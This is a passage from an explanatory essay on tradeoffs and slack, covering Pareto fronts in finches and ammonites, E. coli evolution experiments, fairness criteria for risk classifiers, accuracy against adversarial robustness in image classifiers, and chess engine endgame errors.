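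which means that the weighted arrows from *x* to the corners cancel out. To bring *x* closer to every corner, a step would have to make an angle of less than 90 degrees with all three arrows, and no step can do that if the arrows cancel.

The weights depend on the habitat. In the simplest case, fitness falls in proportion to the squared distance from each archetype. If the two tasks in the example are weighted 70 to 30, the fittest species is at (3, 0), closer to the archetype for the more important task. The result holds for any number of traits, so three tasks should produce a flat triangle even if biologists measure fifty traits. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) found that looser assumptions usually give similar shapes with slightly curved edges.

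Shoval and colleagues applied the theory to existing measurements of Darwin's ground finches. The data cover five traits of the beak and body, but two combinations of them, roughly body size and beak shape, account for 99% of the variation. The birds fill a triangle on a graph of these two combinations. The cactus finch is at one corner and uses its long beak to reach insects and nectar. The large ground finch is at another and crushes large, hard seeds with its thick beak. The small ground finch is at the third and eats small, soft seeds. The species in between do a mixture of these tasks.

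To test the fit, Shoval and colleagues compared the area of the smallest triangle around the data with the area of the data's convex hull, the shape a stretched rubber band would make around the points. The closer the ratio of the two areas is to 1, the better the triangle fits. They then shuffled each trait among the birds 10,000 times, and the shuffled data almost never fitted a triangle as well as the real data.

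If this interpretation is right, finches face binding tradeoffs, and no single beak is best for every food. But the test uses only body measurements, not measurements of how well the birds crack seeds, so a triangle is evidence of optimization only if other processes rarely produce one.

### Triangles without optimization

Sun and Zhang, in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, found that processes other than adaptive optimization easily produce shapes that look like Pareto frontiers. They examined ParTI, a program that Shoval's group developed to find such shapes in biological data. In one test, they simulated data sets of 100 species whose traits drifted at random along a family tree, without selection. ParTI detected a significant frontier in 75 of 100 data sets, whereas an unbiased test should detect one in about 5.

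The cause is shared ancestry, since closely related species inherit similar traits. If three groups split long ago and diverged, their members form three clusters that look like the corners of a triangle. A test that shuffles traits among all species treats them as unrelated, so it wrongly counts inherited similarity as evidence of optimization. When Sun and Zhang simulated species that were all equally related, ParTI found no significant frontiers.

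ParTI also leaves many decisions to the researcher, such as which traits to leave out. On random data with no family tree, it gave a false positive 4% of the time. When Sun and Zhang ran 40 versions of the analysis on each data set, at least one version gave a significant result in 81% of the data sets, about the rate expected from 40 independent tests (1 − 0.96<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.80).

The finch data have a further problem. They cover many birds but only six species, so the biologist Pim Edelaar objected that they contain at most six independent points. In their *Response to comment* (2013), Shoval and colleagues reported that new statistical tests still supported the theory. Sun and Zhang reply that these tests showed that the real measurements lie closer to a flat plane than shuffled ones do, and that this is true of almost any biological data because traits usually vary together. For example,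 large birds tend to have both longer wings and longer beaks, whether or not selection has optimized either.

Shoval's group defended the method in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues). Their new test shuffles traits only between species that share an immediate ancestor, which preserves most of the family resemblance. Two triangles were still significant. One came from the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid (P = 0.012). The other came from body mass and lifespan (P = 0.024), using data that Szekely, Korem and colleagues had collected on 2,105 warm-blooded species for *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (2015). Bats, shrews and whales are near the corners of that triangle.

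Adler and colleagues also point out that mass extinctions twice reduced the ammonites to a handful of genera, whose descendants each time spread out to fill the same triangle. This is stronger evidence than the shape alone, because random drift from a few survivors would be unlikely to recreate it. But Sun and Zhang cite a different test that also allows for ancestry and showed no significant frontier in the ammonites, the mammals or the finches. Adler and colleagues reject that test because the artificial data it generates include extreme values, which make its triangles 13 times larger than the real one on average.

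The ammonites therefore remain a plausible case of optimization, but the finch triangle is weak evidence. Adler and colleagues don't report a finch result from their new test. Biologists still use the finches as a textbook illustration, as in *ParTIpy*, a newer software package for the same kind of analysis.

Shoval and colleagues also suggested more direct tests. A biologist could measure how well organisms perform each task and look for a mutant that beats the existing ones at all of them. Finding one would show that the existing organisms were not on the frontier.

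### Bacteria just below the frontier

Researchers can measure performance more directly in bacteria. *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (Schuetz and colleagues, 2012) studies the network of chemical reactions that *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, uses to turn sugar into energy and new cells. The *flux* of a reaction is the rate at which material passes through it. In steady growth, a cell must make and use up each intermediate chemical at the same rate, and this requirement defines the set of feasible fluxes.

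The researchers compiled 44 sets of fluxes from experiments that traced labelled carbon atoms through the cells. They compared these with the fluxes that would be best for each of 54 possible objectives. No single objective or pair explained all 44 sets, but a combination of three did: getting as much energy as possible from the sugar, building as much cell material as possible from it, and keeping the total flux through the network low, which saves resources.

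All 44 sets lay within 0.025 of the frontier for these three objectives, on axes where the frontier runs from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the objectives partly because they fitted the data, and with more objectives almost anything looks closer to the frontier. But 10,000 random feasible sets of fluxes were much further away on average. Mutants of another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, with strongly disturbed fluxes also fell well below their own frontier. Evolution therefore probably brought the 44 sets close to the frontier, since feasible fluxes don't automatically lie near it.

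The bacteria were still not exactly on the frontier. Schuetz and colleagues attribute the gap to the cells' need to adjust when conditions change. Right at the frontier, a cell has little choice of fluxes, but slightly below it many different combinations do almost equally well. For example, the flux through one reaction could be anywhere from 3 to 11 millimoles per gram of cells per hour at the same distance from the frontier. The researchers calculated how much a cell would have to change its fluxes to move between five growing conditions. Moving between the measured fluxes required significantly smaller changes than moving between the exact optima for each condition.

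They also tested this explanation on bacteria that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating supplies of glucose and acetate. The population had split into two types, one that grew faster on glucose and one that switched faster to acetate. In a sample of 15 strains, the fast switchers needed smaller changes in flux between the two foods than their ancestor did, as the explanation predicts. They had also moved closer to the frontier. The ancestor must have had some slack, because its descendants could improve on both counts.

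If ease of adjustment counts as a fourth good, much of the remaining gap may not be slack. It would be like the workshop's "lost" hours, which the staff spent resting. A bacterium that always lived in one condition would gain nothing from the gap, but one perfectly tuned to today's food might do badly when the food changes.

### More than 20 years on glucose

An organism can be near the frontier in its usual habitat but far from it in a new one. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. Every day, researchers move one hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) reports that the bacteria's competitive fitness on glucose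 had risen by about 70% after 20,000 generations. The ancestor therefore had a lot of slack in the flasks, however well adapted it was to its old habitat.

The flasks also contain citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food. Leiby and Marx's figures imply that the flasks' citrate supplies about 12 times as much carbon as their glucose. After 50,000 generations, or more than 20 years, only one of the 12 populations had evolved the ability to eat it. The other 11 had missed a large gain despite constant, intense selection. Eating citrate was not an obvious improvement in Wentworth's sense, since selection can't favour an ability until mutations have produced it. But the result shows that even a strong optimizer can leave a lot of slack when it can search only through small, random changes.

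### Do unused abilities decay through tradeoffs or neglect?

The experiment selects for growth on glucose, so the ability to grow on other foods is largely an omitted good. Cooper and Lenski reported in 2000 that the bacteria had lost much of this ability by 20,000 generations. The losses were similar across the populations and came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest. This suggested that the mutations that improved growth on glucose impaired it on other foods.

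Neglect could also explain the losses. A mutation that disables an unused ability does no harm in the flask, so selection doesn't remove it, and such mutations slowly accumulate. Researchers can test the two explanations with *mutators*, bacteria with faulty DNA repair that mutate about 100 times as often as normal. If neglect is the cause, mutators should lose much more than normal bacteria do. Cooper and Lenski found only a slight difference, which seemed to favour a tradeoff.

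Leiby and Marx then found a fault in the measurements. The earlier study had used a standard kit that detects respiration with a dye that changes colour. When they repeated the test, the evolved bacteria appeared to have become worse even at using glucose, although they were clearly growing better on it. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly on a range of foods. The table shows how often the evolved bacteria grew faster or slower than their ancestor.

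| | Faster at 20,000 generations | Slower at 20,000 generations | Faster at 50,000 generations | Slower at 50,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |

Bacteria with a normal mutation rate improved on other foods more often than they declined, even after 50,000 generations. Heavy losses appeared only in the mutators and only late in the experiment, as we would expect if neglect caused them.

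A simple calculation shows why the mutation rate matters so much. Suppose that a disabling mutation arises in an unused gene once in every million cell divisions. If selection ignores it, the chance that a population still has the working gene after *t* generations is about *e*<sup>−*t*/1,000,000</sup>. After 50,000 generations this is 95%. With a mutation rate 100 times higher, it falls below 1%. (The rate is invented, and real abilities usually depend on several genes.)

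Leiby and Marx found another sign of accumulated damage. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and lower temperatures can partly compensate for this. At 50,000 generations, the mutators had completely lost the ability to grow on a food in 61 cases. In 35 of these, they could grow on it again at 30°C instead of 37°C. The other bacteria regained growth in only 6 of 23 such cases.

Some losses probably came from tradeoffs. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, which is hard to explain by neglect alone. Leiby and Marx concede that only experiments on individual mutations could settle the cause of each loss. Cooper's (2014) commentary, *The Origins of Specialization*, describes most of the early changes as side effects of selection, some of which broadened what the bacteria could grow on while others narrowed it. Tradeoffs may therefore have mattered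 more at the start and neglect more later.

An omitted good can thus disappear even when its loss brings no benefit. Unlike the cuts in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, most of the mutators' losses seem to have freed no useful resources. Such losses can happen on the frontier or far inside it, so slack doesn't protect an omitted good from neglect. But preventing them should require giving up much less of other goods. If researchers had occasionally grown the bacteria on the other foods, selection would have removed many of the damaging mutations without necessarily slowing growth on glucose.

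For example, one mutator in the experiment belongs to a lineage that feeds on material from dead cells. Despite its high mutation rate, it kept most of its ability to use other foods because it still needed that ability.

### Evidence from yeast

*Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* describes how to separate the two causes in yeast that live on a single food. A tradeoff should do less harm to growth on foods that the cell breaks down through the same chemical pathway as its usual food, because similar tasks are less likely to interfere with each other. Neglect should do the most harm where a whole pathway is no longer used. Under either explanation, losses should be greater on unfamiliar foods, so finding that pattern would not be enough to show which is right. Leiby and Marx looked for this pattern in *E. coli* and found no clear relationship between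 how similar a food was to glucose and how much growth on it had changed.

In other experiments, researchers remove a single gene from yeast, and some of the resulting strains grow better than normal yeast in a particular laboratory medium. Sun and Zhang suggest that the missing genes are probably harmful in that medium but useful in other environments. If so, yeast faces a tradeoff between environments, and removing one of these genes improves growth in that medium but worsens it where the gene is useful.

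Whether tradeoffs appear also depends on which abilities selection acts on. Leiby and Marx note that bacteria can specialize within tens or hundreds of generations when several foods are present at once or the habitat varies from place to place. Under those conditions, selection acts on several abilities together, and tradeoffs seem to cause most of the specialization. In Lenski's flasks, selection acts mainly on one ability, so a tradeoff between using different foods can easily go unnoticed.

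### Decathletes and overall ability

Tradeoffs between abilities can be hard to detect, as human athletes show. The decathlon's ten events make different demands on the body. According to *Estimation of factors contributing to level differences in Japanese university decathlon athletes*, the 100 metres requires strong legs and rapid force, while the 1,500 metres depends mainly on endurance. An athlete who trains for one might well become worse at the other.

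Comparing athletes may not reveal this conflict, because some are fitter or better coached and do well at everything, like the least wasteful farms in the Y model. The obvious remedy is to compare athletes with the same total score, or to subtract each athlete's average from their results.

But this correction can create an apparent tradeoff. Suppose the ten scores are equally variable and, apart from overall ability, independent of each other. Subtracting each athlete's average makes his ten differences add up to zero, so a result above his average in one event has to go with results below it elsewhere. The correlation between the differences for any two events is then −1/9, or about −0.11, even though no event interferes with another.

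The problem is greater when several events use the same ability. *Predicting high-performance decathlon career best* describes an analysis by Cox and Dunn of results from the 1990s, in which the 100 metres, 400 metres, 110-metre hurdles and long jump formed one group, and the high jump and 1,500 metres formed another. A fast sprinter may score above his own average in all four events of the first group, so his average in the other six must be below it. His 1,500 metres will then tend to look poor for an athlete of his standard, even if his sprinting speed doesn't slow him over that distance.

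A training experiment would be a better test. Coaches could randomly choose some decathletes to do extra sprint training and see whether their 1,500-metre times got worse. They would have to keep endurance training the same, because otherwise the athletes might slow down simply from doing less of it.

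## Classifiers: accuracy against fairness and robustness

A training experiment on decathletes would take years, but researchers can run a similar one much faster on a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. They can train the same classifier for different objectives and compare the results. The usual objective is accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right, so anything else people want from it is an omitted good.

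Fairness and robustness are two such goods. Fairness concerns how a classifier's decisions and mistakes differ between groups of people. Robustness means still giving the right answer when somebody makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Mathematicians have proved that some combinations of these goods are impossible, but trained classifiers often fall well short of the proven limits.

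### Fairness criteria that conflict

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that the rating meant the same for both groups, because black and white defendants who received it reoffended at similar rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, and that these similar reoffending rates made unequal error rates unavoidable.

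Her argument starts from the *base rate* *p*, the share of a group that reoffends. The tool misses a share FNR of these people (the false negative rate), so in a group of *N* people it correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR)*N*. Its *precision*, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

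FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two invented groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B, with A's precision | Group B, with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 | 16 |
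| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |

If the classifier is equally precise for both groups, people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B. If that rating adds 12 months to a sentence, those in group A serve an average of 1.8 months more than those in group B. If the classifier instead has equal error rates for both groups, a high-risk rating is correct 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B.

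Chouldechova's data cover 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If a classifier had the same precision and the same false negative rate for both groups, this difference in base rates would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

COMPAS produces scores, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that serve as probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that within each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30%, for example, reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do not reoffend.

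A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

Two groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, meaning the tool predicts everyone's future perfectly. Kleinberg and his co-authors showed that a tool can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and that it can come close to meeting them only if the data come close to one of those two cases.

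No algorithm or human judge can avoid this conflict, but its size depends on how accurately they predict. If the tool in the table had a precision of 95% and missed 5% of the people who reoffend, the false positive rates would be 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B, so the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

### Which kinds of fairness reduce accuracy

These proofs show conflicts between fairness criteria. Whether fairness reduces accuracy is a separate question, and the answer depends on the criterion. Like an environmental rule, a fairness rule only removes options, so it can't improve the accuracy of a classifier that is already as accurate as possible.

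Some fairness rules lower accuracy no matter how good the data or training is. If a perfect classifier would flag 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B, a rule that requires flagging equal shares of both groups would force at least 30 mistakes, reducing accuracy from 100% to at most 85%. Chouldechova considers equal shares reasonable in hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

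A perfect classifier already has equal error rates, so requiring them can reduce accuracy only when prediction is imperfect. The size of any reduction is an empirical question.

### Four public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how much accuracy was lost by making predictions fairer in four programmes that could help only a limited number of people. One in Johnson County, Kansas, planned to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. Another helped inspectors in San Jose, California, choose which apartment buildings to visit. A third identified the 10,000 students in one region of El Salvador who were most likely to drop out. The fourth, which the researchers designed from public data, selected 1,000 appeals by teachers for classroom funding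 that were likely to fail.

In each case, accuracy meant precision, the share of those selected who turned out to have the problem. Fairness meant equal recall, where recall is the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. Before any correction, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity in recall between students of normal age for their grade and older ones reached 250%.

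The researchers corrected this by setting a separate cut-off score for each group. They ranked each group's members by score, calculated recall (the share of the group's need the programme would have reached) at each point in the ranking, and chose cut-offs that equalized recall across groups while keeping the total number of places the same. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as a real programme would have to.

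The correction removed most of the disparity, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four programmes. None of the differences in precision was statistically significant (P values from 0.47 to 0.84). In an initial test of many models on the Kansas data, the average change was −0.06 percentage points, or 0.3 of a person out of 500. More elaborate models that combined the best predictor for each group did no better, and did worse for small groups.

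Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because people near the cut-off have similar risks. Suppose the last 20 people selected from one group each have a 50% chance of returning to jail, and the next 20 people in line from the other group each have a 48% chance. Swapping them lowers the expected number of correct selections by 0.4, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of precision.

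This explanation works even if the original models had no slack. A classifier that maximizes precision alone may already be on the frontier, at a point like the far end of the circle, where giving up a little precision gains a lot of fairness. The four programmes are therefore good evidence that fairness can improve a lot with little loss of precision, but weak evidence that the original models had slack.

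The loss could be larger elsewhere. Rodolfa and his co-authors expect it to grow when a programme has more places, because the cut-offs may then have to move further to equalize recall. It could also grow when the data predict outcomes much better for one group than for another. They tested one definition of fairness, in programmes that offer help, and did not study punishments, where false positives matter more. Some comparisons covered few time periods, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

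### When the records are biased

Accuracy usually means agreement with recorded outcomes, which can be wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, 50 of whom would repay, but past lenders wrongly recorded 20 of those 50 in group B as bad risks.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Agreement with records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
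| Classifier that reproduces the records | 50 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Classifier that identifies everyone who would repay | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |

Treating the groups equally raises accuracy by 10 points, but someone who checked the classifiers against the records would conclude that it lowers accuracy by 10 points.

*How to be fair?* (2024) describes a 2019 paper in which Wick and colleagues tested this idea by adding more and more bias to a dataset. They scored classifiers on both fair and biased versions of the data, and argued that the accuracy-fairness tradeoff is false. But they acknowledged that all but one of the fairness methods they tried failed under *selection bias*, in which the people in the data are unrepresentative. *How to be fair?* would have predicted different results for selection bias. It also found that reweighing, a standard correction that gives some examples more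 influence in training, corrected for selection bias but not for wrong labels, so anyone correcting the data has to know what is wrong with it.

*ABCFair* (2024) used a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels, which is rare in real data. Classifiers trained on the biased labels showed the usual tradeoff between accuracy and fairness when scored against biased labels. When they were scored against the unbiased labels, accuracy and fairness rose together, and the methods that had seemed to offer the best tradeoff did worse. One dataset can't show how often biased labels explain a reported tradeoff.

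Biased records can also hide unfairness. In Kansas, the outcome was a return to jail. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, equal recall among those who return to jail doesn't guarantee that the programme reaches equal shares of the people who need help in each group. Policing may also explain part of the difference in base rates between groups in the COMPAS dispute.

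### Accuracy that depends on fragile clues

Small changes to an image can destroy a classifier's accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It classified 93.8% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker changed each pixel by up to about 3% of its range.

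The main defence is *adversarial training*. At each step, a program looks for the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered image. This makes classifiers more robust but usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered images, called *clean accuracy*.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. Each case belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is also +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability *p*. Each weak clue is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose average is very slightly above zero for class +1 and equally far below zero for class −1.

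Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. Each is almost useless alone, but their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so for class +1 it is positive about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can move this mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to turn the strong clue from +1 into −1.

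Tsipras and his co-authors proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − *d*, its accuracy under this attack can't exceed *pd*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.01, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 19%.

The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier that makes mistakes in only 1% of all cases must go against the strong clue in at least four fifths of that 5%. The attack makes the weak clues look as if they came from the other class. The 95% of cases in which the strong clue is right then look just like the cases in which it was wrong before the attack. The classifier therefore goes against the strong clue in at least four fifths of these cases too, and gets at most one fifth of them right, which is 19% of all cases.

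| Clean accuracy (*p* = 0.95) | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

In this example, each of the last few points of accuracy lowers the limit on robustness by 19 points. More data would not raise this limit, because it follows from the data's distribution and applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of that distribution.

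In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the workshop, where output first rises without reducing upkeep. With only a few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy.

### Distances between real images

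Yang and his co-authors replied that real images don't resemble the constructed data. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for the smallest distance between a test image and any training image from a different class.

| Collection | Largest change allowed to each pixel | Smallest distance between classes |
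|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.224 |

In two of the collections, they found a handful of duplicate or very noisy training images that didn't fit this pattern.

If images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to attacks of up to size *r* by assigning each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacked image is at most *r* from its original, which belongs to the right class, and at least 2*r* − *r* = *r* from every other class, so no other class is closer. In the data that Tsipras and his co-authors constructed, however, the classes overlap, and the attack is as large as the distance between the class averages.

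This argument shows that the classifier exists but not how to find it. Finding the nearest possible image requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, while a real classifier has to learn from a limited sample. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that this can be a serious obstacle. For linear classifiers on some well-separated data, robust learning requires more examples as the number of measurements per example grows, while ordinary learning does not. The distances may also be less informative than they look. They depend on the pixel that differs most, so even two photographs of cats are probably far apart.

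Experiments by Yang and his co-authors also suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, and about 93% of them under attack. On new images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could therefore represent a rule that was accurate and robust on its training images, but the rule didn't generalize well.

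Better training sometimes improved both accuracy and robustness. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one classifier's clean accuracy on house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, so the classifier trained without it had been inside the frontier. On CIFAR-10 the gains from dropout were smaller, and some classifiers became slightly less robust.

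### More data, larger models and longer training

Later work found much larger joint gains. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and artificial ones made by an image generator. With only the original images, clean accuracy was 77.2% and accuracy under attack was 56.9%. With 90% artificial images, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%, so more data added about 17 points to each.

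A larger model and longer training helped both goods as well.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Previous leader in their comparison | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Smaller transformer | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Larger transformer | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| Smaller transformer, three times the training | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| Larger transformer, five times the training | 95.8% | 75.0% |

(These figures come from a stronger set of attacks than the ones in the test of artificial images.)

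More computing power is an additional resource, so these gains moved the frontier outward, as better engines did for cars. But Wu and colleagues also found some slack. Their training method has a setting that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Raising it from 2 to 3 reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% and slightly increased accuracy under attack. Raising it from 3 to 6 reduced both, although the losses in robustness were so small that they might be due to chance.

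Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to estimate how far such gains could go. They trained 233 combinations of models and datasets, using artificial images made to resemble those in CIFAR-10, and fitted an equation of roughly this form to the results:

loss = *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *E*.

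The loss measures a classifier's errors. *N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and *D* is the number of training images, so the first two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The estimate of *E* corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack, even with perfect artificial images.

The equation also showed that the previous best classifier was too large for its training data. With the same computing budget, a model less than a third of its size, trained on more images, was about 1 percentage point more robust. With a larger budget, Bartoldson and his co-authors reached 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% on clean images.

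Scaling up the same method to reach 90% would be impractical. It would take an estimated 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The paper's best model used a little over 10<sup>21</sup>. The 90% limit is quite uncertain because the prediction extends the fitted curve to nearly a billion times more computation and assumes that neither the type of model nor the training method improves.

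### How people do on the same images

To check the predicted limit, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong, and they got about 64% of them right. If people would get the other 7,371 right, human accuracy on all 10,000 images would be about 90.5%, very close to that limit.

The researchers classed 727 of these images as invalid because neither the people nor the language model GPT-4 could reliably recognize the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object from another class, and most people made the same mistake as the classifier. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%.

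The human sample was only three people, all from the research team, so the close match between their performance and the fitted limit may be partly coincidence. The attacks were also designed to fool the model, and people might do worse against attacks designed to fool them. But even a few clear examples of invalid images complicate Yang and his co-authors' argument. The photographs in CIFAR-10 may be far apart, yet a permitted change can turn one of them into what people see as a different object. A classifier that kept the original label would count as robust under the usual definition, even though people would consider the label wrong.

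### What robustness still costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones, because papers on robustness rarely report how much their methods reduce clean accuracy. The table shows average results.

| Test | Clean accuracy of robust classifiers | Points below the best ordinary classifier | Points below an ordinary classifier of similar design |
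|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

These averages include methods from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy robust classifiers lose today. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers average only 5.9 points below the best ordinary one. The matching of classifiers by design is also rough. For about half of them, nobody had published a result for the same design, so Bunzel had to use a related one. The comparison may understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy when the training data are the same, because many robust classifiers learned from millions of additional artificial images.

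The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's audit scores 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. It dates from 2024 or earlier, since the audit's CIFAR-10 entries end that year. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists a model by Bartoldson et al. as the most robust, at 73.7%, perhaps from an older version of the leaderboard. The best score before Bartoldson et al. was 71%, so either figure is a gain of only a few points.

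If the estimate of human performance is roughly right, about 10 points of the best classifier's 25-point shortfall under attack come from the benchmark itself, because the attacks produce images that people also misread. The other 15 or so reflect limits of data, models and training methods, since people classify those images correctly. No one has proved that classifiers can't recover these 15 points.

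The loss of clean accuracy is harder to explain. Wu and his co-authors' best model reaches 95.8%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. More data and better training might close that gap. But Tsipras and his co-authors point out that ordinary classifiers beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile clues that people ignore. If the last few points of accuracy depend on those clues, a robust classifier will have to do without them, even if it becomes as good as people at using everything they can see.

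## Trained AI policies: how close they come to the best possible score

For photographs, researchers have to estimate the best possible score from fitted curves or from a few people's answers. For some games, programmers have calculated perfect play, so researchers can count how often a trained program falls short of it. Language models have no comparable standard, but researchers can calculate how far the models have moved from their starting point and when moving further does harm.

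### Chess endgames with exact answers

Chess as a whole is unsolved, but computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces. *Endgame tablebases* list each position's result under perfect play and the moves that achieve it. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compares these tables with the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself.

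Leela's neural network suggests moves, and a search then explores what might follow. The researchers tested a weak network from the start of training and a strong one from much later, each alone and with a search of 400 simulations. They used positions where the choice of move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it made the result worse, for example by turning a win into a draw. The table adds up their results for six types of four-piece endgame, a total of 20.6 million positions.

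| | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With both training and search, Leela made one mistake in about 29,000 positions, so it had almost no slack left. It made none in three-piece endings. But these endings are simple, and *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that Haque and colleagues also found five-piece endings that were much too hard for the best network, even with a deep search.

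In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) compared the networks of Leela and Stockfish, another leading program, on endings with up to five pieces. They set both to the same playing strength, below the programs' best. Without search, Leela's network chose a move that gave up the win in 1.3% of winning positions, and Stockfish's did so in 1.5%. In endings with a king, bishop and knight against a king and pawn, the figures rose to 3.4% and 4.3%.

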